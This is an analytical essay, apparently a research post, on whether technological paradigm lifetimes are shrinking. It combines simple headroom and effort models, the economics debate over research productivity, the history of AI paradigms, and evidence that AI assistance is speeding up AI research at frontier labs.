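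But each further halving of the takeover time shortens the lifetime by less. The next halving gives a lifetime of 23.5 years, and even an instant takeover would leave it at 20. Lifetimes can keep shrinking only if successors also appear sooner, which adoption data don't measure.

Faster adoption also helps incumbents when they are new. If a technology takes the lead 5 years after launch instead of 15, and still loses it 34 years after launch, it leads for 29 years instead of 19. By then its users may have learned to use it, bought compatible equipment and agreed on standards, all of which a successor has to match or replace.

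Recorded music and home video give opposite results. The tape deck took eight years to take off and the CD player took one, yet CDs lasted slightly longer, 29 years from launch until downloads overtook them, compared with 27 for cassettes. CDs also led the market for longer, about 20 years compared with less than ten for cassettes. In home video, the video recorder took five years to take off and the DVD player took one, but the faster technology had the shorter life. Discs overtook tapes about 30 years after the first video recorders, and streaming and downloads overtook discs after about 20.

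The data on 12 markets also include the intervals between generations, which grew longer in five markets and showed no clear pattern in two. The other five markets had only two generations each, and so only one interval, which is too few to show a trend. In televisions, games consoles and steel making, newer generations took off sooner even as the intervals between generations grew. Intervals between generations are not lifetimes, and many of these generations are too minor to count as paradigms, but the data show that new generations can take off faster even when they arrive less often.

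The internet spread quickly, and nothing has replaced it. The share of Americans using it rose from 20% in its second year of commercial use to 60% in its seventh and about 90% two decades later. Its size has made even its parts hard to replace. Engineers published a new version of its addressing system, IPv6, in 1998 because the old one was running out of addresses, but many networks still use the old one. Newer technologies that spread just as fast, such as the smartphone and generative AI, have given people more reasons to use the internet.

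## What could shorten lifetimes, and what could hold them steady?

A paradigm can end because engineers run out of ways to improve it, or because researchers develop something better. A simple model of each shows what would have to change for lifetimes to shrink. Both models use invented numbers for illustration.

### The headroom model

Suppose engineers can improve a technology by a factor $H$, its headroom, before they reach its physical limits. If performance grows at a continuous rate $g$, the headroom lasts

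$$L = \frac{\ln H}{g}$$

years. A technology with a billionfold of headroom that doubles every two years has ln *H* = 20.7 and *g* = 0.35, so it lasts about 60 years. A technology with only sixfold headroom that improves by 3% a year also lasts about 60 years. Fast improvement is therefore compatible with a long life, as long as there is a lot of room to improve.

In this model, lifetimes shrink only if improvement speeds up or headroom falls. Headroom has to fall a long way to make much difference. At the same rate of improvement, it would have to drop from a billion to about 32,000 to cut a lifetime from 60 years to 30.

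Rates of improvement range from 3% to 65% a year across fields, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016). If a technology can improve a thousandfold before reaching its limit, those rates give lifetimes from about 230 years down to 11. Basnet and Magee think the rates differ partly because progress is slower when changing one part of a product forces engineers to redesign several others. This would explain why lifetimes differ between fields, but not why they would shrink over time.

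The formula gives the time until improvement stops, which can come well before a paradigm loses the lead. Jet airliners cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s, but they still lead because nobody has built a better replacement.

### The effort model

In the second model, a paradigm ends when researchers have done enough work to replace it. Suppose the total effort since the field began grows at a rate $s$, and each paradigm ends when that total reaches $m$ times what it was at the end of the last. Each paradigm then lasts

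$$L = \frac{\ln m}{s}$$

years. If effort grows 4% a year and $m$ is 4, every paradigm lasts about 35 years. Each replacement takes four times as much work as the one before, but by then the field is also doing four times as much work a year.

If each replacement instead takes the same amount of additional work, lifetimes fall to about 17, then 10, then 7 years. They eventually halve every 17 years, the time effort takes to double. For lifetimes to halve every decade, effort would have to grow by about 7% a year.

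Lifetimes also fall if effort starts to grow faster, as it might if AI took over much of the research. With growth of 40% a year, the 35-year lifetime falls to about 3.5 years. The change takes time, because the new work has to outweigh all the earlier work. If growth jumps to that rate just as a paradigm begins, that paradigm lasts almost nine years and the next one lasts four.

| Yearly effort | Work needed to end each paradigm | Successive lifetimes |
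|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | Four times the previous total | 35, 35, 35 years |
| Grows 4% a year | The same addition each time | 17, 10, 7 years |
| Growth jumps from 4% to 40% | Four times the previous total | 8.6, 4.0, 3.6 years, then about 3.5 |
| Stops growing | Four times the previous total | 75, 300, 1,200 years |

Even the jump to 40% shortens lifetimes only for a while, and then they hold steady at a lower level. For lifetimes to keep shrinking, we have to assume either that replacements don't get much harder to develop or that the growth of effort keeps rising. If the work required instead rises about as fast as the work done, lifetimes stay steady.

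### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have debated nearly the same question. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of performance divided by the number of researchers. They use the equation

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha A^{-\beta} S$$

where $A$ is performance, $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

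The two versions of the effort model correspond to different values of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is zero, every thousandfold improvement takes the same amount of additional work, so paradigms with equal headroom have shorter lifetimes as effort grows. If $\beta$ is above zero, improving performance by a factor $H$ multiplies the total work required by $H^\beta$, and lifetimes stay constant when effort grows at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate that $\beta$ is 0.2 for computer chips. At that value, a thousandfold improvement takes about four times the total work, and a billionfold improvement takes about 63 times.

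Their evidence is strongly against a $\beta$ of zero. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, while research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, rose 18-fold. If research productivity had been constant, chips would have improved 18 times faster at the end than at the start. The 18-fold increase becomes anywhere from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which firms' spending is counted, and 347-fold for Intel alone, but every version shows a large decline in research productivity.

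Research productivity also fell for most of the crops and diseases studied, though by one measure it rose for cotton. Across the whole US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat.

The chip figures come from a single paradigm, and a new paradigm might make ideas easy to find again. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility, giving the example of steam being followed by electricity and later by semiconductors and gene editing. They reply that if new paradigms had this effect, research productivity across the economy should not have fallen, but it fell 41-fold.

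They acknowledge that research on entirely new products could be an exception. All the additional researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number worked on new ones and remained as productive as ever. They think this is unlikely, but they can't rule it out because their economy-wide data don't separate the two kinds of research.

### Replies to Bloom

One objection is that exponential growth is an odd standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had already doubled about 25 times, so the latest doubling added around 32 million times as much density as the first. Needing some 20 times as many researchers for that does not seem like a decline. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the argument about lifetimes, because if physical limits allow a paradigm a certain number of doublings, its lifetime depends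 on how much work each doubling takes.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Bloom and colleagues never measured ideas directly. They linked patents to research spending for American firms of all kinds from 1977 onwards, and found that patents per dollar of research rose. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and 0.48% at the end. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning those that differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, also rose. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas.

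These results don't imply that paradigms will get shorter, though. Fort and colleagues find a fairly steady link between a firm's productivity growth and the *percentage* growth of its stock of patents. A firm with twice as many patents needs twice as many new ones to achieve the same percentage growth. Unless patents per dollar also double, the firm has to spend more on research, much as in the steady-lifetime version of the effort model. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay on this debate, puts the rise in patents per dollar at about 50% since 1977, but adds that the data are too variable to be sure they rose at all. Research spending roughly tripled over the same period.

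The reply that most directly supports shorter lifetimes comes from Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an additional dollar of research had at least doubled. On one standard assumption, it rose from 8.8% to 23.5% a year. Since firms normally keep investing until the return just covers the cost, some cost must have risen too. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research had both fallen, so they conclude that research results were losing their commercial value faster, as rivals replaced them sooner. A separate estimate, based on how much firms cut their own research when rivals did more, suggests that the rate of obsolescence had about doubled.

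If so, the commercial life of an innovation roughly halved in three to four decades. But an innovation can lose its value without any change of paradigm. One of their examples is VisiCalc, a 1979 spreadsheet program that lost its lead within a few years to a Lotus program introduced in 1983, though people still use spreadsheets. The finding is good evidence that products face quicker competition, but much weaker evidence that paradigms are getting shorter.

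### Better tools and more researchers

Heylighen gives the fullest account of why innovation should speed up. More efficient technology frees time and money for research and lets people develop, test and share new ideas with less effort. Communication then spreads each improvement to people who can improve it further. His example is Wikipedia, where strangers can build on each other's work. He estimates that the speed of sending information increased about 100-billion-fold in 200 years, from couriers on horseback to fibre-optic cables.

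Heylighen illustrates the feedback with a pair of equations from Korotayev and colleagues:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a(bT - N)N \qquad\qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = cNT$$

$N$ is population, $T$ is the level of technology, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. This is Korotayev's feedback loop between population and invention. Heylighen suggests that the loop continued in another form after population growth slowed, because healthier and better educated people each contribute more ideas.

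The second equation makes technology's growth rate proportional to the number of people, just as Kurzweil's feedback equation makes computing's growth rate proportional to spending. Both therefore assume that $\beta$ is zero, an assumption Bloom and colleagues tested and rejected. If $\beta$ were zero for the American economy, the 23-fold rise in research effort should have made productivity grow 23 times faster. Better tools surely help researchers, but over this period they didn't help enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

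That may not be true of every period. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short online essay, argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, partly because more people are looking. On this view, the improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty, and the slower growth of the past 50 years is an exception.

The number of people looking can't keep rising as it has. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, report that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. They estimate that this expansion brought in less able people and cut researchers' average ability by 49%. That would explain a factor of about two in the eightfold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found between the 1960s and the 2000s. (Bloom and colleagues think their measure already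 allows for this, since less able researchers earn less.)

The decline in ability should end when the share of workers in research stops rising. But the number of researchers would then grow only as fast as the workforce. If the workforce grew 1% a year, lifetimes in the effort model would lengthen from 35 to 139 years, unless better tools or automation made up for the slower growth in researchers.

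### Old technologies that improve under threat

The models also don't account for how an old technology often improves rapidly in response to a successor. Historians call this the sailing-ship effect, because shipbuilders greatly improved sailing ships after steamships began to compete with them in the 1820s.

In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow found such a "last gasp" in twenty years of data on every firm that made carburettors, which mixed fuel and air in car engines before fuel injection replaced them. They argue that a last gasp can give established firms false hope, but can also defeat the new technology. According to Rita McGrath, a writer on business strategy, Snow saw the same pattern in steel bicycle frames after aluminium ones appeared, and in CISC computer processors after a simpler type, RISC, began competing with them.

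Some of an old technology's apparent improvement may come from its retreat to the uses it suits best, which raises its average performance even if no individual product improves. But firms can also improve the old technology by borrowing from the new one. For example, Intel's CISC processors have for decades translated their complicated instructions into simpler steps much like those of RISC, and they kept their lead in personal computers.

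Suppose a successor starts with a tenth of the old technology's performance and improves by 30% a year (all rates here compound continuously). If the old technology improves by 10% a year, the successor catches up in about 12 years. If the threat prompts a last gasp that raises the old technology's rate to 20%, catching up takes 23 years. But the old technology would have to improve 100-fold over those 23 years, compared with about threefold in the slower case. Few mature technologies can still improve that much, so a last gasp will usually delay replacement rather than prevent it.

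### Lock-in

Even a better technology can take a long time to replace an older one. Frenken and Leydesdorff note that a new paradigm has to compete with the momentum invested in the old one. Some of that momentum is equipment that companies have already paid for. Suppose a factory's current machine makes parts for 60 cents each, while a new machine of the same type would make them for a dollar each, including the purchase price. A rival technology that makes them for 80 cents, also including the purchase price, will win every order for new machines. But the factory should keep its old machine until it wears out, unless the rival's full cost falls below 60 cents.

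Standards can protect an old technology for much longer if its successor can't use them, because no user gains by switching alone. More than half the world's railway track still has the gauge George Stephenson used two centuries ago, but that didn't protect his steam engines, because diesel and electric locomotives run on the same rails. Generative AI likewise runs on existing computers and phones. A technology that had to replace those devices would face much more resistance.

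Lock-in can also reduce the search for alternatives. Heylighen suggests that a major paradigm may dominate people "psychologically and economically" so much that they lose interest in alternatives until its progress stalls. He doubts that this regularly delays new paradigms today, when so many innovations compete at once, and he expects such delays to get shorter as new technologies spread faster.

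Other evidence suggests that established firms have become harder to displace. Asterisk describes research showing that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones. The causes are unclear but could include market power and regulation. Bloom and colleagues mention the possibility that established firms are shifting their research towards defending their position. Such research would count as effort in the model without bringing a successor paradigm any closer. But an established firm can keep its lead by adopting a new technology, so a paradigm can be replaced even when the leading firms stay the same.

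### Why the trend can reverse

None of these forces has to change steadily in one direction. If growth in effort rises from 4% a year to 8% and later falls to 2%, lifetimes in the effort model fall from 35 years to 17 and then rise to 69, given time to settle at each rate. Research on a new problem can also get easier before it gets harder. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of some cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then declined.

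A technology's headroom, or how far it can be improved, depends on physics and doesn't rise or fall steadily from one paradigm to the next. Engineers had little room to shrink vacuum tubes but far more to shrink transistors on a chip, so a short-lived paradigm came before a very long-lived one. If the next way of building computers has little headroom, lifetimes will fall again, even if research doesn't speed up.

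## What would shrinking lifetimes imply for AI paradigms?

AI research has had several paradigms since the 1950s, some nested within others, as in computing. At the broadest level, researchers have changed their approach twice. Symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote rules and logic for a machine to follow, led the field from its founding in 1956. Around 1990 researchers turned to statistical learning, which estimates probabilities from data. Since 2012 they have mostly used deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers of adjustable connections.

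Within deep learning, the leading design for handling language changed in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that processes all the words in a passage together. Developers then improved transformers mainly by scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

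| Level | Approaches, with the year each began to take over | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Symbolic AI (1956), statistical learning (about 1990), deep learning (2012) | 34, 22, at least 14 years |
| Network design for language | Recurrent networks (about 2014), transformer (2017) | 3, at least 9 years |
| Main source of gains in training | Scaled pretraining (2020), reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | 4, at least 2 years |

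Dates of invention would be misleading here, because neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt built one, the Perceptron, in the late 1950s. Deep learning would already be 40 years old if counted from 1986, when a paper in Nature showed how to train networks with several layers.

The date for statistical learning is the least certain. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes a gradual change that reached different fields at different times. IBM was training speech recognizers on large collections of text in the 1970s but didn't call the work AI. Judea Pearl published his influential book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in language processing by about 1992, and the textbook that taught the new approach to most students came out in 1995.

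At the broadest level, the second interval was about a third shorter than the first. If the third had shrunk by the same proportion, deep learning would have lost the lead in 2026. It hasn't, but it would have to keep the lead until 2034 to outlast statistical learning. With only two finished intervals, there is a 50% chance that the second would be shorter without any trend. For network designs, the current interval is already three times as long as the previous one.

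The intervals between AI paradigms shrink if the list mixes levels. One such list runs from symbolic AI (1956) to statistical learning (1990), deep learning (2012), the transformer (2017), scaled pretraining (2020) and reasoning (2024). Its intervals are 34, 22, 5, 3 and 4 years, and their length halves about every 21 years. The list mixes levels because it starts with whole approaches to AI and ends with ways of training one kind of network.

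### Hao's count of 16,625 papers

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, looked for changes in how researchers approached AI. Her team at MIT Technology Review downloaded the abstract of every paper from 1993 to November 2018 in the AI section of a large online archive and tracked how often particular words appeared.

They found three shifts. By the early 2000s, words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" had given way to "data", "network" and "performance". Researchers had discovered that a useful rule-based system needed far too many rules. Neural networks then pulled ahead of other learning methods after 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Reinforcement learning rose after October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

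Hao concluded that each decade essentially had its own leading technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. By this account, AI paradigms have each lasted about a decade, and their lifetimes have not been shrinking.

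Her data cover only the last three of these decades, and even there the ten-year intervals come partly from naming one leader per decade. Her charts show several methods competing through the 1990s and 2000s without a clear winner. Knowledge-based systems were also a kind of symbolic AI, and Bayesian networks and support vector machines were kinds of statistical learning. Grouping them this way gives changes in about 1970, 1990 and 2010, or two intervals of 20 years followed by one of at least 16.

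Her dates also show that the trend at the broadest level is fragile. If statistical learning took over in 2000 rather than 1990, the finished intervals are 44 and 12 years, and deep learning has already lasted longer than statistical learning did.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist Hao interviewed, thought the 2020s would be no different from earlier decades, so the era of deep learning might soon end. That era has not ended, almost seven years into the decade.

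### Did reasoning replace pretraining?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning partly passes Dosi's test, because it gave engineers new problems to work on, such as writing tasks that a program can grade. But it didn't make pretraining obsolete. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model use it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining.

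Pachocki also published measurements of OpenAI's pretraining since GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. They use log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Lower is better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. An observer in 2025 could reasonably have thought that pretraining was finished as a source of progress.

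Progress in pretraining then sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Perplexity itself, the exponential of this number, fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. The size of the change is uncertain. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Even so, pretraining seems to be another method that improved again after stalling.

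If reasoning is an addition to pretraining and not its successor, there has been no change of paradigm at this level since 2020.

### What the historical record would imply

Someone could take any of the historical trends and apply it to AI. The answers range from months to more than half a century.

| Historical reading | What it describes | Length of an interval starting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
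| Kurzweil's halving every decade | Paradigm shifts of any size | about 8 months |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | Milestones in the history of life and civilization | about 1 year |
| Modis's newer curve | Milestones since the domestication of fire | about 27 years |
| Computing hardware since 1942 | Successive technologies for the same job | 14 to at least 55 years |
| Perez's list | Economy-wide revolutions | 33 to 63 years |

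These figures describe different things, so they don't contradict each other. In Modis's newer list, all of AI shares one milestone with big data and social media. The hyperbola therefore implies that something as important as AI or nuclear energy should arrive within about a year, not that researchers will soon replace the transformer. Kurzweil's halving isn't tied to a particular scale of change, so it could apply to milestones that large or to changes within AI, such as replacing the transformer.

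The economy-wide record, by contrast, covers periods longer than a single AI paradigm. Perez places AI inside an information revolution that began in 1971, and AI researchers have changed their general approach twice since then. Her 50-year average may help estimate how long economies will keep reorganizing around computers and AI, but it is almost no help in estimating how long deep learning will last within that period.

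Successive technologies in one industry are a closer match, but AI methods differ from hardware. A new AI method can often run on computers that companies already own, so its developers face less lock-in than the developers of a new kind of chip, which may need new factories. But companies have also bought chips and written software that suit transformers, and a method that ran badly on them would be at a disadvantage. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 14 to 55 years in the table are at best a rough guide.

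### What researchers have forecast

In January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a World Economic Forum meeting that "a new brand or paradigm for AI architectures" would emerge within three to five years. He thought it might avoid the limitations of existing systems.

LeCun has since acted on this view. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he had left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and that he called the industry "completely LLM-pilled", meaning obsessed with large language models. He argued that these models have succeeded because language is easy, and that they don't deal with the physical world.

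LeCun's forecast can't be judged yet, because its window runs from 2028 to 2030. He predicted that a rival to large language models would emerge, which could happen even while they keep improving, as they have a great deal since he made the forecast. He was also talking about architectures, so he could be right even if deep learning continues. If a successor to the transformer emerges in that window, it will come 11 to 13 years after the transformer, compared with three years between recurrent networks and the transformer. A correct forecast would therefore be evidence that the intervals between architectures are getting longer.

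Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the winning image-recognition system of 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, divides the recent past differently. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research from 2026 onward. On these dates the ages shorten from eight years to six, but he allowed an error of a few years either way, and starting the age of scaling in 2019 would make both seven years long. All three ages also describe how researchers make progress within deep learning.

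So far the evidence on Sutskever's forecast is mixed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also discloses that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This fits an age of research better than an age of scaling. But "recent years" includes part of the period that Sutskever assigned to scaling, so Kaplan's account doesn't show a change around 2026. And one of the year's most striking developments was OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining, the method that Sutskever associated with the age of scaling.

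Pachocki's forecast will be tested sooner. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms for training models as early as 2027. These could lead to a new paradigm or just improve pretraining.

### How much progress came from a few large changes?

The time between large changes in AI matters a great deal if most progress comes from those rare changes, but a paradigm can remain productive for a long time without a large change if progress comes from many small improvements.

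Researchers first need a way to compare old and new models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many of them into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI uses such scores and data on training compute to estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

At that rate, algorithms become a thousand times more efficient in under four years. Transistor counts improved by about 35% a year, so AI algorithms achieve the same total improvement about five times as fast as chips did. This is a reason to expect shorter paradigms in AI than in hardware, unless AI methods have correspondingly more room to improve, and nobody knows how much room they have.

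The transformer probably accounts for much of the earlier gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small models, together with others from the literature, explained less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the gains they could account for came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

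Reasoning was probably the next change of comparable importance. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Two OpenAI models show this more directly. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity), but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. At six points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken almost four years, but OpenAI released the models eleven months apart.

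These two changes came seven years apart, but a single interval can't show a trend. They also don't account for all progress. Raschka expects some future gains to come from "fairly boring work" on pretraining, such as deciding how much computer code to include in the training text.

### AI that does AI research

The best argument that AI paradigms will be shorter than past ones is that AI systems now do much of the research, and no earlier technology could design its own replacement. This matters because, in the effort model, paradigm lifetimes fall when research effort starts to grow faster.

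There is some direct evidence of this at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

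A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add:

$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{algorithms}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

Suppose algorithms supply 60% of the growth. If compute keeps growing at the old pace, doubling the total means raising the contribution of algorithms from 60% to 160% of the original total, a 2.7-fold increase. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase about sevenfold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate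 their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

On the same assumption, ten times as much labour gives about three times as much research effort. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the United States grew by 4.3% a year, and at that rate an increase of that size takes about 27 years. If Cotra is roughly right, Anthropic achieved it in about a year.

### How solid is the evidence?

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

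The cause is uncertain too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

With research compute unchanged, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double software progress. If research compute also tripled (an invented figure), labour would have to rise only about 1.4-fold. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

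The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to AI doing research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later. In that case, a change of method made progress faster, and there is no reason for the acceleration to compound.

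This explanation fits the public capability scores well. It fits OpenAI's pretraining less well, because that sped up in 2026, long after OpenAI had adopted reasoning. But pretraining is a different measure, and its speedup may have had causes other than AI assistance. It should be possible to tell the two explanations apart fairly soon. Anthropic's progress should accelerate again as its models improve if AI assistance is the main cause, but continue at its new, steady rate if reasoning training is.

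Other estimates of the speed-up are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast raise the overall pace of progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress.

### Would the acceleration continue?

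Lifetimes would keep shrinking only if AI's contribution to research grew faster than the problems got harder. Suppose software that is twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much research. In the equation from Bloom and colleagues, the number of researchers then rises in proportion to performance $A$, which gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha A^{1-\beta}$$

Whether paradigms get shorter or longer then depends on whether $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below or above 1. If each paradigm improves performance tenfold, each lasts half as long as the one before when $\beta$ is 0.7, and twice as long when $\beta$ is 1.3.

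A shortage of compute for experiments makes paradigm lifetimes less likely to shrink. With Tadepalli's exponents and fixed research compute, doubling labour raises research effort by only 46%, and lifetimes shrink only if $\beta$ is below 0.55. If $\beta$ is 0.7, each paradigm would last about 40% longer than the one before. Lifetimes can therefore shrink or grow for the same difficulty of finding ideas, depending on whether compute for experiments limits research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

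Forecasters often estimate a number $r$, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the equation above, $r$ is 1/$\beta$ when growth is steady, so an $r$ above 1 means acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that past estimates of efficiency include algorithms that became more valuable as developers used more compute. Those extra gains would disappear if compute stopped growing.

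In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when it trains with three times as much compute, but only 2.5 times as efficient when it trains with last year's compute. Using the lower figure reduces the estimated growth rate, and $r$ with it, by about a quarter. He thinks the correction is probably small in practice because he guesses companies compare each model with a recent one. The correction would be bigger for changes as large as the transformer, whose benefits built up over years of growing compute.

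### Short paradigms and fast progress

Faster research can also lengthen a paradigm's life, since researchers can use AI to improve the approach they already have. That seems to have happened so far, as Anthropic's progress doubled and OpenAI's pretraining sped up sevenfold without either company replacing deep learning. Faster progress may use up deep learning's room for improvement sooner, but AI researchers may also find ways to extend it.

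A rapid series of new paradigms would not necessarily bring rapid progress either. Six one-year paradigms that each double performance would improve it 64-fold, while a single paradigm lasting all six years could improve it a thousandfold. Overall progress depends on the improvement per year, and frequent replacement may only mean that each new approach soon stops improving.

AI in the 1990s is a partial example. After enthusiasm for rule-based expert systems collapsed, researchers tried insect-like robots, genetic algorithms, artificial life and software agents. Communications of the ACM describes this period as more pluralistic and more interesting. Yet attendance at AI conferences fell until about 1999. One philosopher's 1996 textbook treated artificial life as part of one of the three main approaches to AI, but it soon faded as a field. Statistical methods made steady progress in speech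 and language, but the number of new approaches was a poor guide to how much AI as a whole was achieving.

Short paradigms would cause trouble for regulators even if overall progress were slow, because measures designed for one approach can miss the next. Pachocki wants companies to use perplexity when they agree on limits to AI development. Kaplan objects that perplexity doesn't capture reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o and o3 look almost the same by this measure. Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) worries that if frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters will be much harder to enforce.
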